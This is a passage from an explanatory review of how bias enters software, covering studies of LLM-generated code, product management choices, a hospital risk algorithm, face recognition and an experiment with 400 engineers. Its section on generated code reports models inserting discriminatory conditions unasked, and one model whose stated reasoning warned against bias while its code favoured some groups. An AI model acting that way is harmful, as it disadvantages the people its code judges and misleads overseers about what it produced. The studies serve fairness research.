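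These studies show that developers often rely on shortcuts, which sometimes leads to wasted work, and the experiments show that testers favour inputs that ought to succeed. The link between these shortcuts and discrimination is an inference. The inference is strong for the name form, because a developer who tries only names like her colleagues' cannot discover that the form rejects others. It is much weaker as a general claim about how often cognitive biases harm particular groups, because neither field study traced an error's effects on users.

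### Discrimination in generated code

The evidence of unfairness is more direct for code that language models write, because researchers can test the code itself. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave four models 343 programming tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, a licence or a job. Each task described a person by relevant attributes, such as a university subject, and by attributes that should not matter, such as gender and religion. The researchers ran the code on imaginary people who differed in only one of the attributes that should not matter, and counted the code as biased if its answers differed. One task asked for a function that picks out people suited to journalism. The model's code required a degree in journalism and also excluded anyone who was transgender, although nothing in the instructions suggested this.

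Between 28% and 61% of the programs were biased, depending on the model. The models did not all reproduce the same prejudice. Among programs that favoured a racial group, those from GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people and those from a Google model white people. Asking for fairness often increased bias. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness, the biased share rose from 61% to 73%. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning brings out the model's stereotypes, but they did not test this explanation. A separate checking program, which listed the attributes each task required and removed any others from the code, cut the biased share by 65% compared with GPT-3.5 alone.

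*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote biased code less often when they reasoned step by step first. The researchers asked nine models to write code that scores job applicants, college applicants or patients, in prompts that did not mention fairness. When the models wrote code directly, 64% of the programs treated groups differently, compared with 40% when they reasoned first. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, the share fell from 56% to 7%. Code for medical treatment was biased most often, with 54% of programs biased even after reasoning.

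Part of this improvement may not be real. The researchers also rated the quality of the code with a tool that checks for errors and poor style. The three models whose bias fell most (Llama2-13B, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen3-32B) also had the largest drops in quality. Bias changed much less in the other models whose quality held up or fell only slightly, and it rose a little in one of them. The bias checker looks for rules that add or subtract points for a group, so a broken program that never scores anyone could count as fair. Sun and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between fairness and quality. The two studies used different models and instructions, and only Rabbi's team asked for fairness, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

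Careful reasoning did not guarantee fair code. In one case, a model's written reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging certain groups, but its code gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

These percentages are limited evidence about software in use. All the models tested are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may have different rates. The tasks also invited misuse of gender, race or religion by listing them among the available data and asking the model for a decision about people, unlike a developer's request for a name form.

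### Models with the same blind spots

Models that check a developer's work can make errors similar to the developer's own. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers had eight models grade pieces of work, sometimes telling them that the work was a revision and had already received a certain score. Seven of the eight gave lower grades when they had this information. The effect was weakest for code review, which is somewhat reassuring for software teams.

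Wording can also change a model's advice. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tested models on pairs of software dilemmas that were logically identical, except that one version contained a misleading cue, such as a mention of past success. For the name form, a prompt with such a cue could ask whether to keep the old rules and add that they had never caused trouble. Earlier tests with these dilemmas found that the cue changed the model's choice in 6% of cases for anchoring and 35% for hindsight. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. But the average rate fell from about 13% to 6% when the models first had to state the relevant engineering practices and the instructions warned them against bias. The study tested only low-cost models and measured changes in their decisions, not harm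 to users.

Models also make assumptions about who the user is. *LUCid* (2026) found that when a question depends on where the user lives and the location isn't given, models assume a Western setting in most answers instead of asking. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that models gave financial figures in US dollars about 80% of the time and in the local currency about 17%. Neither study looked at forms. But a model that assumes an American user could plausibly suggest a form with first-name and last-name fields that accept only the letters A to Z, and a developer with American colleagues would see nothing odd in that.

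It is unclear whether she would accept such a suggestion. Zhou and colleagues saw developers paste in code without reading it, and Rabbi's team saw models write discriminatory conditions, but neither study tested whether developers let discriminatory code through. A reviewer could easily spot a line that explicitly excludes transgender people, but a two-character minimum for names mentions no group. Because the name form discriminates indirectly, it would also pass the tests that Rabbi's and Sun's teams used, which detect direct discrimination by looking for code that treats people differently because of a listed attribute such as gender or race.

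## What managers choose to build, measure and ship

Even if the developer of the name form had tried a one-letter surname and found the fault, her manager could have decided that people with such names were too few to matter, or that the fix was not worth a day's delay. Managers choose whom a product is for, what to measure as a proxy for its goal, which number counts as success, and when the product launches. Each of these choices can leave a group worse off even when every engineer is careful.

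### The target user

Managers decide whom to build for partly by judging demand, and much of their evidence comes from early users. If those users are mostly men, a good product for women can look like a bad one. *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments* (Cao, Koning and Nanda, 2024) measured this effect on Product Hunt, a website where about 20 new technology products compete for votes each day. The voters are investors, engineers and other people in the start-up business, and about nine in ten are men.

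The researchers studied 5,742 products that young companies launched between October 2016 and October 2018. To estimate whom each product was for, they used software that maps words by meaning, and checked whether the words in the product's launch description lay closer to "she" and "woman" or to "he" and "man". Clue, the period tracker, scored as strongly female-focused, and Hims, which sells treatments for hair loss and erectile dysfunction, as strongly male-focused. Women were more likely than men to vote for products that scored as female-focused, which supported the measure.

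Visits to the websites of the most female-focused quarter of products grew at the same pace as visits to those of gender-neutral products in the six months before launch, but grew about 45% less in the year after. The most male-focused quarter kept up with the gender-neutral products, so the gap does not come simply from selling to only half the population. The founders' sex does not explain it either, because the gap was about as large among all-male teams. The gap may be smaller than 45%, because elsewhere in the paper the researchers read a fall in the logarithm of visits directly as a percentage, which exaggerates large falls. If they did the same here, the gap is nearer 36%.

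These comparisons alone cannot rule out that products for women were worse in some way that only showed after launch. The ideal experiment would send extra women to the site on randomly chosen days. Cao and colleagues approximated this with the site's daily newsletter, which goes out just after 7 a.m. Pacific time and mostly covers products launched earlier. When it features a product for women, more women visit the site that day. The researchers counted only new products submitted before 7 a.m., so founders could not have picked the day in response to the newsletter. The products launched on these days did not differ measurably from those launched on other days in focus, founders or earlier growth.

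The newsletter therefore changed the audience but not the products. The gap between products for men and products for women was widest on days when the newsletter was most male-oriented, and shrank to about zero on days when it was most female-oriented. If products for women were simply worse, they should have done equally badly on both kinds of day. The newsletter did not change how men voted or help male-focused products, which suggests that the additional women made the difference. The researchers could not see exactly how, and they studied only one platform.

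The founders in this study had already chosen women as their market, but the reaction of a mostly male crowd made that choice look like a mistake. Female-focused products were less likely to raise venture capital in the following years, and their websites used fewer software tools, a sign that the founders had put less work into them. Both differences shrank when the newsletter had drawn more women. Knowing that the crowd is male does not solve the problem, because a founder with 100 testers who counts only the women has about ten opinions, too few to convince an investor. Founders who had been more active on the site did no better.

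### The proxy

American hospitals run programmes that give very sick patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

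The tool used a patient's past insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. It worked well by that standard, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the hospital wanted to find illness, and cost was only a proxy for it. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

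Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but this corrected only a small part of the difference.

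The researchers then trained three new models on the same data with the same method, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. The table shows this group's share of all patients' costs and illnesses, and the percentage of the group who were Black. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

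| What the model learned to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They ran this test on existing records, so it did not change who received care.

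*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a team at an American e-commerce company arrived at a label. One of the two researchers worked there as a data scientist for six months. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team first defined a good lead as someone whom a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as anyone with a score above 500.

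Each step was sensible, but it also changed who would benefit. Software that matched people to dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of a loan, but it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached a dealer, but dealers might have met customers they usually overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not say which version is fairer, and nobody on the team explicitly debated it. The choice was settled by which data the company had and how much it would cost to get more. This was a single project, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the company.

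Even the form of the label can matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research on choosing taxpayers to audit. An algorithm that predicted how much tax a person had misreported selected very different people from one that predicted only whether the amount exceeded a threshold.

### The metric

Companies often decide whether to release a change by running an A/B test. They show the new version to a random group of users, leave the others with the old one, and compare the averages. Suppose a shop tests a new checkout page, and its older and younger customers both buy one item a month on average. With the new page, customers under 65, who are 90% of the total, buy 2% more. Older customers buy 5% less, perhaps because the text is smaller. Purchases rise by 0.9 × 2% − 0.1 × 5% = 1.3% overall, so the manager releases the page.

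| Customers | Monthly purchases, old page | Monthly purchases, new page | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 900,000 | 918,000 | +2% |
| 65 and over | 100,000 | 95,000 | −5% |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,013,000 | +1.3% |

A standard report contains only the bottom row. A per-group report would add the two rows above it, and the manager could then look for the cause. If a larger font only restored older customers' purchases to their previous level, the average gain would rise to 1.8%, so the shop also loses money when the manager doesn't look for the cause.

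The smaller a group is, the more it can lose without affecting the decision. In this example, the average stays positive until older customers' purchases fall by 18%. If they were only 1% of customers, they could stop buying altogether and the average would still rise by almost 1%. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on the design of A/B tests, also warns that a positive average can hide harm to some groups, and that effects on groups are harder to estimate than the average effect. For a group with a tenth of the customers, the margin of error is about three times as wide as for the average. But if purchases vary equally in both groups, a test just large enough to detect the 1.3% average gain would be slightly more likely to detect the 5% loss among older customers, so the manager would miss the loss only because nobody had checked that group's results.

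In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) analysed thousands of experiments at the professional network LinkedIn using the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income inequality between countries. The index measures how unevenly something, such as visits to the site, is spread across individuals, so it does not require a list of groups. Changes that left the average the same often helped some users and hurt others, and the teams responsible often had not intended this. Some of the unintended effects were good. For instance, making the site faster mainly helped the least active members, who may have slower devices and connections.

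*Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022), a later study of LinkedIn, examined more than 100 experiments from 2021. LinkedIn had excluded 2% of its members from all the experiments as a comparison group. The changes increased the average number of pages and job adverts that members viewed, but men benefited more than women. The difference came mainly from members who had been inactive. Inactive men responded more, while inactive women visited the site less than they would have without the changes. By January 2022, after further changes, the gap had faded. The researchers caution that such a gap does not prove the product unfair, since men and women may want different things from it.

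Per-group reports can also raise false alarms, especially when a company runs hundreds of tests a day. Friedberg and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests, about 5% of which truly affected two groups differently. Directly comparing the groups' gains produced a false-discovery rate of 81%, even after the usual correction for running many tests. The researchers' statistic, which measures how far the groups are from equal averages, produced no false alarms and detected 74% of the real differences. They restricted their alerts to men and women because LinkedIn lacked data on other genders.

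### The launch date

A deadline can determine what a team leaves out. The developer of the name form would probably drop her tests of unusual names if the work overran, and the Digital City's volunteers ran out of time to change the command keys. A manager who sets an optimistic schedule makes such omissions more likely.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, about using generative AI responsibly. The pressure to ship comes up repeatedly in their paper, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so a manager who stopped a release could miss a promotion. Another trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool because so many teams had to review a product before it went to market.

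In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use meant, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. While 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, only 30% had tested for fairness or bias. The share of AI products that go untested may not be 70%, because only about half of the respondents were product managers, and some may have used AI tools at work without building them into a product. Respondents who reported committed leaders, written principles or policies, or clear incentives also reported more fairness testing. Since the same people reported both, the survey cannot establish that leadership or incentives caused the testing. Companies that already care about fairness may have all of these things.

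Product managers in this study saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by their superiors, while earlier research found that engineers and designers see them as "gatekeepers" who decide. Smith and colleagues warn that if engineers leave ethical decisions to product managers, and product managers leave them to executives, it is unclear who is responsible. The researchers relied on managers' descriptions of their work and did not observe any launches, so the interviews support the claim that managers feel pressure to ship, but not that later launch dates would produce fairer software.

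Managers may also launch a faulty product because they have already spent so much on it, a tendency psychologists call escalating commitment. The company did halt the car-loan project, because its model could barely separate people just above 500 from those just below it, but that failure was obvious to everyone involved. Managers have no such reason to stop a model that works well on average but badly for one group, so a company that readily abandons inaccurate products may still launch unfair ones.

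### Profit or bias?

A defender of these managers could say that they were responding rationally to incentives, not acting on bias. Companies make most of their money from the majority, hospital programmes exist partly to save money, and managers who want a promotion ship on time. On this view, critics who call the choices biased are wrong to treat them as errors.

Passi and Barocas describe how American universities use data to work out the smallest discount that will attract a student. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered a poor student's tuition and split it between four wealthier students who might otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. More accurate predictions would only make this strategy more effective, because the administrators are not misjudging anyone.

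The choice of health costs as the label is better explained by a plausible assumption that had become a habit than by greed. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, programmes like the hospital's do not reduce costs overall but mainly prevent medical crises that lead to expensive emergency care. The model trained on avoidable costs selected more Black patients and was also better at finding the patients who would generate those costs, so a hospital that cared only about money might have preferred it. The researchers nevertheless call the original label reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to reduce costs and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most from it. They add that predicting cost was the usual approach across the industry, and that non-profit hospitals and government agencies use similar tools.

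The Product Hunt results are even harder to explain by profit. Funding varied with which newsletter went out on the day a product launched, though investors have no business reason to care about that. Products for women also had about 18% more monthly visits before launch than products for men, which does not suggest a lack of demand. The investors may still have reasoned well from poor information. If so, they relied on the wrong people's reactions, and testing with the intended customers would have corrected the error.

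Another way to tell ignorance from a deliberate trade-off is to give managers the missing information and see whether they change their minds. If the shop's manager enlarges the font after seeing the per-group report, the original decision came from ignorance, whereas keeping the page despite the reported loss is a deliberate trade-off. LinkedIn eventually cancelled a feature that had seemed harmless on average but had made engagement more unequal. Britain's police chiefs, by contrast, knew that their facial recognition system made more errors for some groups and still lowered the threshold again to get more leads.

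LinkedIn's researchers also devised an exercise that makes such trade-offs explicit. A manager imagines running a company that expects a million visits a week, with 95% of them coming from half of its users. Engineers can reduce that share to 70%, but total visits will fall, and the manager says how large a fall is acceptable. LinkedIn can convert the answer into a number for the manager's aversion to inequality and use it in the Atkinson index. A manager who cares only about the total has an aversion of zero and would accept no loss, while one with an aversion of 0.5 would accept a fall to about 750,000 visits. Most managers never have to state such a preference, so they may not know whether they are sacrificing a group for profit or have just not thought about the trade-off.

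A choice that is rational for a manager can hurt the company. A manager who will be promoted for shipping the checkout page on time has a good reason to skip the report on how it performs for each customer group, although the shop would earn more if the text were fixed. Teaching that manager about cognitive biases would change little, because the manager has not made an error of judgement. Researchers could test whether incentives cause such choices by rewarding some managers for results in each customer group and others only for shipping, then comparing what they release. Smith and colleagues found an association between incentives and fairness testing, but did not run such an experiment.

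## Biased programmers or biased data

On most projects, the people who write a program also choose its data, or work for the people who do. If the program turns out unfair, people can rarely tell from the finished product whether the programmers or the data caused the problem. A company needs to know this before it spends money on retraining or replacing its programmers.

### Better at faces from home

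People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Some time after three months of age, babies start to lose some of their ability to tell apart faces of other races, while rapidly getting better with faces of their own. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar pattern in software.

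They used algorithms submitted to a 2006 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each algorithm compared two photographs, one taken under studio lighting and the other somewhere like a corridor, and scored how similar the faces were. The researchers combined eight algorithms from groups in France, Germany and the United States into one Western algorithm, and five from groups in China, Japan and Korea into one East Asian algorithm. They examined the results for about 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces and 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces. At the strict thresholds that security systems use, the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces.

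A smaller test used 80 pairs of faces, with the Caucasian and East Asian sets matched in age and sex, and measured accuracy across all thresholds. This time both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was far wider for the Western algorithm. Race also affected the algorithms' accuracy more than it affected the accuracy of 26 students who judged the same pairs.

The developers' perception could have caused this. A developer who inspects mistakes by eye, for example, may not notice that two strangers of another race are different people. Phillips and colleagues instead suggested the training photographs as the cause. All the groups had taken part in an earlier exercise whose photographs were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and the East Asian groups may have trained on more East Asian faces before that. But the groups submitted finished programs without their source code or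 training data, so the researchers could not check. The German and Japanese developers differed in background and probably also in the photographs they used, and tests of finished programs cannot separate the effects of the two.

Later tests also measured differences in error rates without examining their causes. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from American government records. False positives, in which an algorithm wrongly matches two different people, were up to 100 times more common for people from some countries than for people from others. Rates were highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians and lowest for Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. When NIST announced the report, Grother named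 training data as a possible link.

Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that recent algorithms, given a photograph of him in profile, could find his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. But the gaps between groups remain. At a single fixed threshold, one algorithm wrongly matched different young men from Poland in about one in 24,000 comparisons, and different young men from Ghana in about one in 1,550. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, American police had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false matches by March 2026.

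Some of the unfairness comes from how photographs are taken, rather than from the programmers or the training data. An algorithm can also fail to match two photographs of the same person, and this depends heavily on picture quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of current test results, gives the examples of lighting that leaves dark-skinned people underexposed and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people. Whoever installs the camera can cause or prevent both problems.

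### An experiment with 400 engineers

To separate the programmers' contribution from that of the data, a researcher has to assign the data at random. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this with about 400 machine learning engineers in *Biased Programmers?*. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people. The data came from an international survey of adults' skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The survey included everyone's actual test score, so the researchers could check all 8.2 million predictions.

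About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. These students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who had 3.9 years of experience on average. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had planned for 200 when they registered the trial under a slightly different title, so the results depend more on students than they had intended.

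The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The comparison group received unrepresentative training data, in which people who fitted the stereotype that men are better at maths were too common.
- Another group received representative data.
- A third group received the unrepresentative data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

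The researchers also varied the incentives within each group. They randomly gave students a higher or lower pass mark and more or less extra credit for doing well, while the freelancers competed for prizes. The researchers scored everyone's predictions against a representative population, so an engineer with skewed data stood to gain by noticing and correcting the problem.

To test for discrimination, the researchers had the programs assess candidates who were identical except for their gender, so any difference in the predictions was due to gender alone. Like the tests of AI-generated code, this method detects only direct discrimination, but the researchers could also compare the predictions with actual test scores to see whether a program underestimated people.

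### How a skewed sample misleads a careful engineer

A hypothetical example shows how data can make a program unfair even when the programmer is not prejudiced. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men take a test, and half of each group scores 60 while the other half scores 40. Both groups average 50. The programmer receives a sample that contains all the low-scoring women and all the high-scoring men, but only half of the high-scoring women and half of the low-scoring men.

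| | People scoring 40 in the sample | People scoring 60 in the sample | Average in the sample | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 25 | 46.7 | 50 |
| Men | 25 | 50 | 53.3 | 50 |

A program trained on this sample learns that men score nearly 7 points higher than women, although their true averages are equal. Changing a candidate's gender from male to female then lowers the predicted score. The engineer could correct this by counting each high-scoring woman and each low-scoring man twice, which brings both averages back to 50. But the sample doesn't show that some of these people are missing, so she needs outside information, such as the results of a representative survey, or at least a reason to be suspicious.

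### What better data achieved

Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. Two-thirds of this benefit came directly from the data, and the other third from the engineers' effort. Those with better data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work improved their results more. Programs built on skewed data could remain wrong about women even after extra work.

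The effort result makes it harder to say whether the people or the data are to blame, because the data affected how hard people worked. It is also a problem for managers who hope to make programs fairer by paying bonuses, because the incentives had more effect on engineers who already had good data than on those whose programs most needed improving.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers' four-page workshop paper gives no effect sizes apart from the one-third share and refers readers to a longer manuscript. Cowgill's May 2026 CV lists the study as a 2020 conference paper, with no journal version (Cowgill, 2026).

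The share of bias that came from the data also depends on how skewed the researchers made the sample. If they had left out only a few high-scoring women, the data would have caused less bias and the engineers' contribution would have looked larger. The experiment therefore shows that bad data can produce biased programs regardless of who writes them, but not what share of the bias in commercial software comes from data.

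The researchers supplied the data in this experiment, but in a company somebody has to choose it. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua called their skewed sample a "dataset of convenience", and teams often use such data because it is cheap and already available. The car-loan team chose credit scores partly because of the data it already had. A biased dataset can therefore result from a decision by a manager or engineer, and one of them also has to decide to replace it.

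### Why a reminder was not enough

The reminder made programs more accurate mainly by reducing variance (how widely the errors scatter), not statistical bias (how far off they are on average). Suppose a program's predictions for women are 6 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Its typical error, counting both, is √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. If a reminder makes the engineer work more carefully and the standard deviation falls to 5 points, the typical error drops to √(6² + 5²) = 7.8 points, but the program still underestimates women by 6 points on average.

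A company that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that its reminder had worked. To find out whether the program had become fairer, it would need to measure the average error for women and men separately.

Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias. Most did not follow it, however, and the resulting programs were worse than those by engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers had anticipated in the registration that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the techniques.

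The success of engineers who understood the guide is weaker evidence than the comparison between whole groups, because the researchers randomly assigned who received the guide but not who understood it. Engineers who could follow it may already have been better at statistics, and might have written less biased programs without it. Still, the result suggests that the correction methods work when capable engineers use them, and that the difficulty is getting people to use them properly.

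### Did it matter who the engineers were?

The researchers also compared engineers by gender, ethnicity and score on an Implicit Association Test about gender and careers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit bias wrote less biased programs. This result does not support blaming unfair software on prejudiced programmers. It agrees with the comma-program study, in which a mostly female group of designers still treated the typical pupil as a boy.

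The experiment does not prove that these characteristics make no difference. Women were 29% of the engineers, or roughly 115 people, with about 29 in each of the four groups. Only about 5%, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino. With numbers this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, particularly between ethnic groups. The researchers also could not assign gender or attitudes at random, so any difference between women and men might partly reflect experience or training.

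The task also limited how much the engineers' opinions could affect the results. The researchers had already decided what the program should predict, for whom, and how they would judge it. An engineer could not choose a worse target, as the makers of the hospital software did when they predicted cost instead of illness, or overlook a group of users. The engineers also had an incentive to be accurate, so even a prejudiced one had a reason to avoid underestimating women. A team's make-up might matter more when the team decides what to build.

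People in the industry do show bias in other settings. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) analysed 60,000 mock video interviews on a platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code quality and problem solving 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, which would put the average woman at about the 45th percentile of men. Automated measures of the code explained only half of the gap. The paper emphasises the role of personal interaction, and the engineers in Cowgill's experiment did not interact with the people whose scores they predicted. So a person might rate a woman unfairly in an interview and still write a program that treats women fairly, if the data is good and there is an objective score to check the program against.

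### What programmers say they would do

Attitudes could also affect whether a programmer tries to correct bias. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, studied this in a five-minute online experiment with 263 programmers in the United States. Each read one of two randomly assigned texts. In one, leading experts agreed that individual programmers share responsibility for combating bias in AI. In the other, experts agreed that this was a job for specialised teams, companies and governments, and that programmers should concentrate on their technical tasks.

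Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, nine statements about their own intentions, including "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." They also answered four questions about equality between social groups, such as whether it is unjust to try to make groups equal. The researchers split participants at the median into those more and less opposed to equality. The table shows the average intention to correct bias.

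| | Read that programmers are not responsible | Read that programmers are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Less opposed to equality | 5.61 | 5.70 |
| More opposed to equality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| All participants | 4.72 | 5.36 |

The text made almost no difference to people who favoured equality, whose intentions were high in both cases. Among people more opposed to equality, it made a difference of 1.3 points, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. Women were less opposed to equality than men on average, but the effect of the text did not depend on gender.

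These answers show that programmers differ in how willing they are to promise to correct bias, and that a message about who is responsible for it can change what some of them promise. This is useful in companies where engineers, product managers and executives each think fairness is somebody else's decision. Low intentions are probably more informative than high ones, because someone who openly says they won't correct bias is unlikely to do so when a deadline is close.

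Strong intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. Participants had just read what "leading experts" considered right, and agreeing with a statement requires no time or sacrifice. Nobody wrote any code, so the study could not measure whether those with stronger intentions would produce fairer programs. Because every participant read one of the two texts, it is impossible to know whether the message of responsibility raised people's intentions or the opposite message lowered them. Participants answered the questions about equality after reading, so the text may have influenced some of those answers.

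Cowgill's experiment suggests that programmers can fall far short of what they intend. Even though their grades or prizes depended on accuracy, most of the engineers who received the guide did not follow its advice, and some of them may have meant to. A message that makes programmers feel responsible might persuade more of them to try, but they would still need to recognise that people are missing from the data, know how to correct for this and do so without mistakes.

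### When two people make the same mistakes

Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially those of the same gender. If one man's program overestimated a candidate, another man's was more likely to do so too. Combining a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than combining two men's, although the women's programs were no better individually.

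The reason is mathematical. Suppose two programs are equally accurate, and the errors of each have a standard deviation of s. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If someone averages the two predictions, the variance of the combined error is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, so its standard deviation is

s × √((1 + r)/2).

With s = 10 points and r = 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 9.5 points, barely better than either program alone. With r = 0.2, it falls to 7.7 points. Each additional program helps less than the one before, because the standard deviation can never fall below s × √r.

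| Correlation between errors | One program | Average of two | Lowest possible, with very many programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These correlations are illustrations, since the workshop paper does not report how strongly the engineers' errors were related or explain why men's errors resembled each other. Men may have tended to choose similar methods, for instance.

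Averaging predictions works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one program scores a candidate 8 points too high and the other 6 points too low, the average is only 1 point too high. Averaging does not remove an error that both programs share. Suppose a man and a woman both train their programs on the sample with too few high-scoring women, and both programs underestimate women by 6 points on average. If each program's errors scatter by 8 points around that level and the correlation between them is 0.2, averaging reduces the scatter to 6.2 points and the typical error from 10 to 8.6. The predictions become more accurate, but they still underestimate women by 6 points on average.

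This explains how both of Cowgill's findings about gender can be true. Women's programs were no less biased than men's, perhaps because everyone in a group had the same data, but their errors differed enough from men's that combining the programs improved accuracy. Combining programs would cancel the shared error only if the second program learned from a sample that did not leave out the same people.

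The engineers did this work in 2019, before AI coding tools were common. Two engineers who now ask the same language model for a program may well make more similar errors than two who write their own, whatever their gender. If so, combining their predictions would help less. The experiment did not test this, because nobody in it used such a tool.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, first reported almost the reverse of what the researchers had found. The article's web address still contains the claim that "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias", though the study had found no evidence that any group was better or worse at this. The site later added a note that it had corrected the headline and text because they misinterpreted the paper. According to the new headline, recorded in We Count's *Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key*, diverse teams are the key to reducing algorithmic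 bias.

That claim also goes too far. The improvement was in accuracy, and each engineer wrote a program alone. The researchers calculated afterwards how well pairs of programs would have done together. A mixed team that writes one program has no separate predictions to average, so it could gain in this way only if its members first built their own versions.

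## Whether diverse teams design fairer software

Unlike Cowgill's engineers, commercial developers usually work in teams that choose their own targets. Team composition means the mix of gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability, background and expertise in a team. People often claim that mixed teams build fairer products, but very few studies have tested this, and figures on who works in software are becoming harder to get.

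### Who builds software

Stumpf and colleagues estimate that most technology designers and developers are men. Some large companies used to publish more detailed figures on their own staff. At Google, Black employees made up 5.7% of the workforce and Latino employees 7.5%, according to Fortune's *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (2025). Women held 32.8% of leadership jobs in 2024, up from 26.7% in 2020, and Black people held 5.1%, up from 2.6%. These figures cover lawyers and sales staff as well as engineers, so they are only a rough guide to who designs the products.

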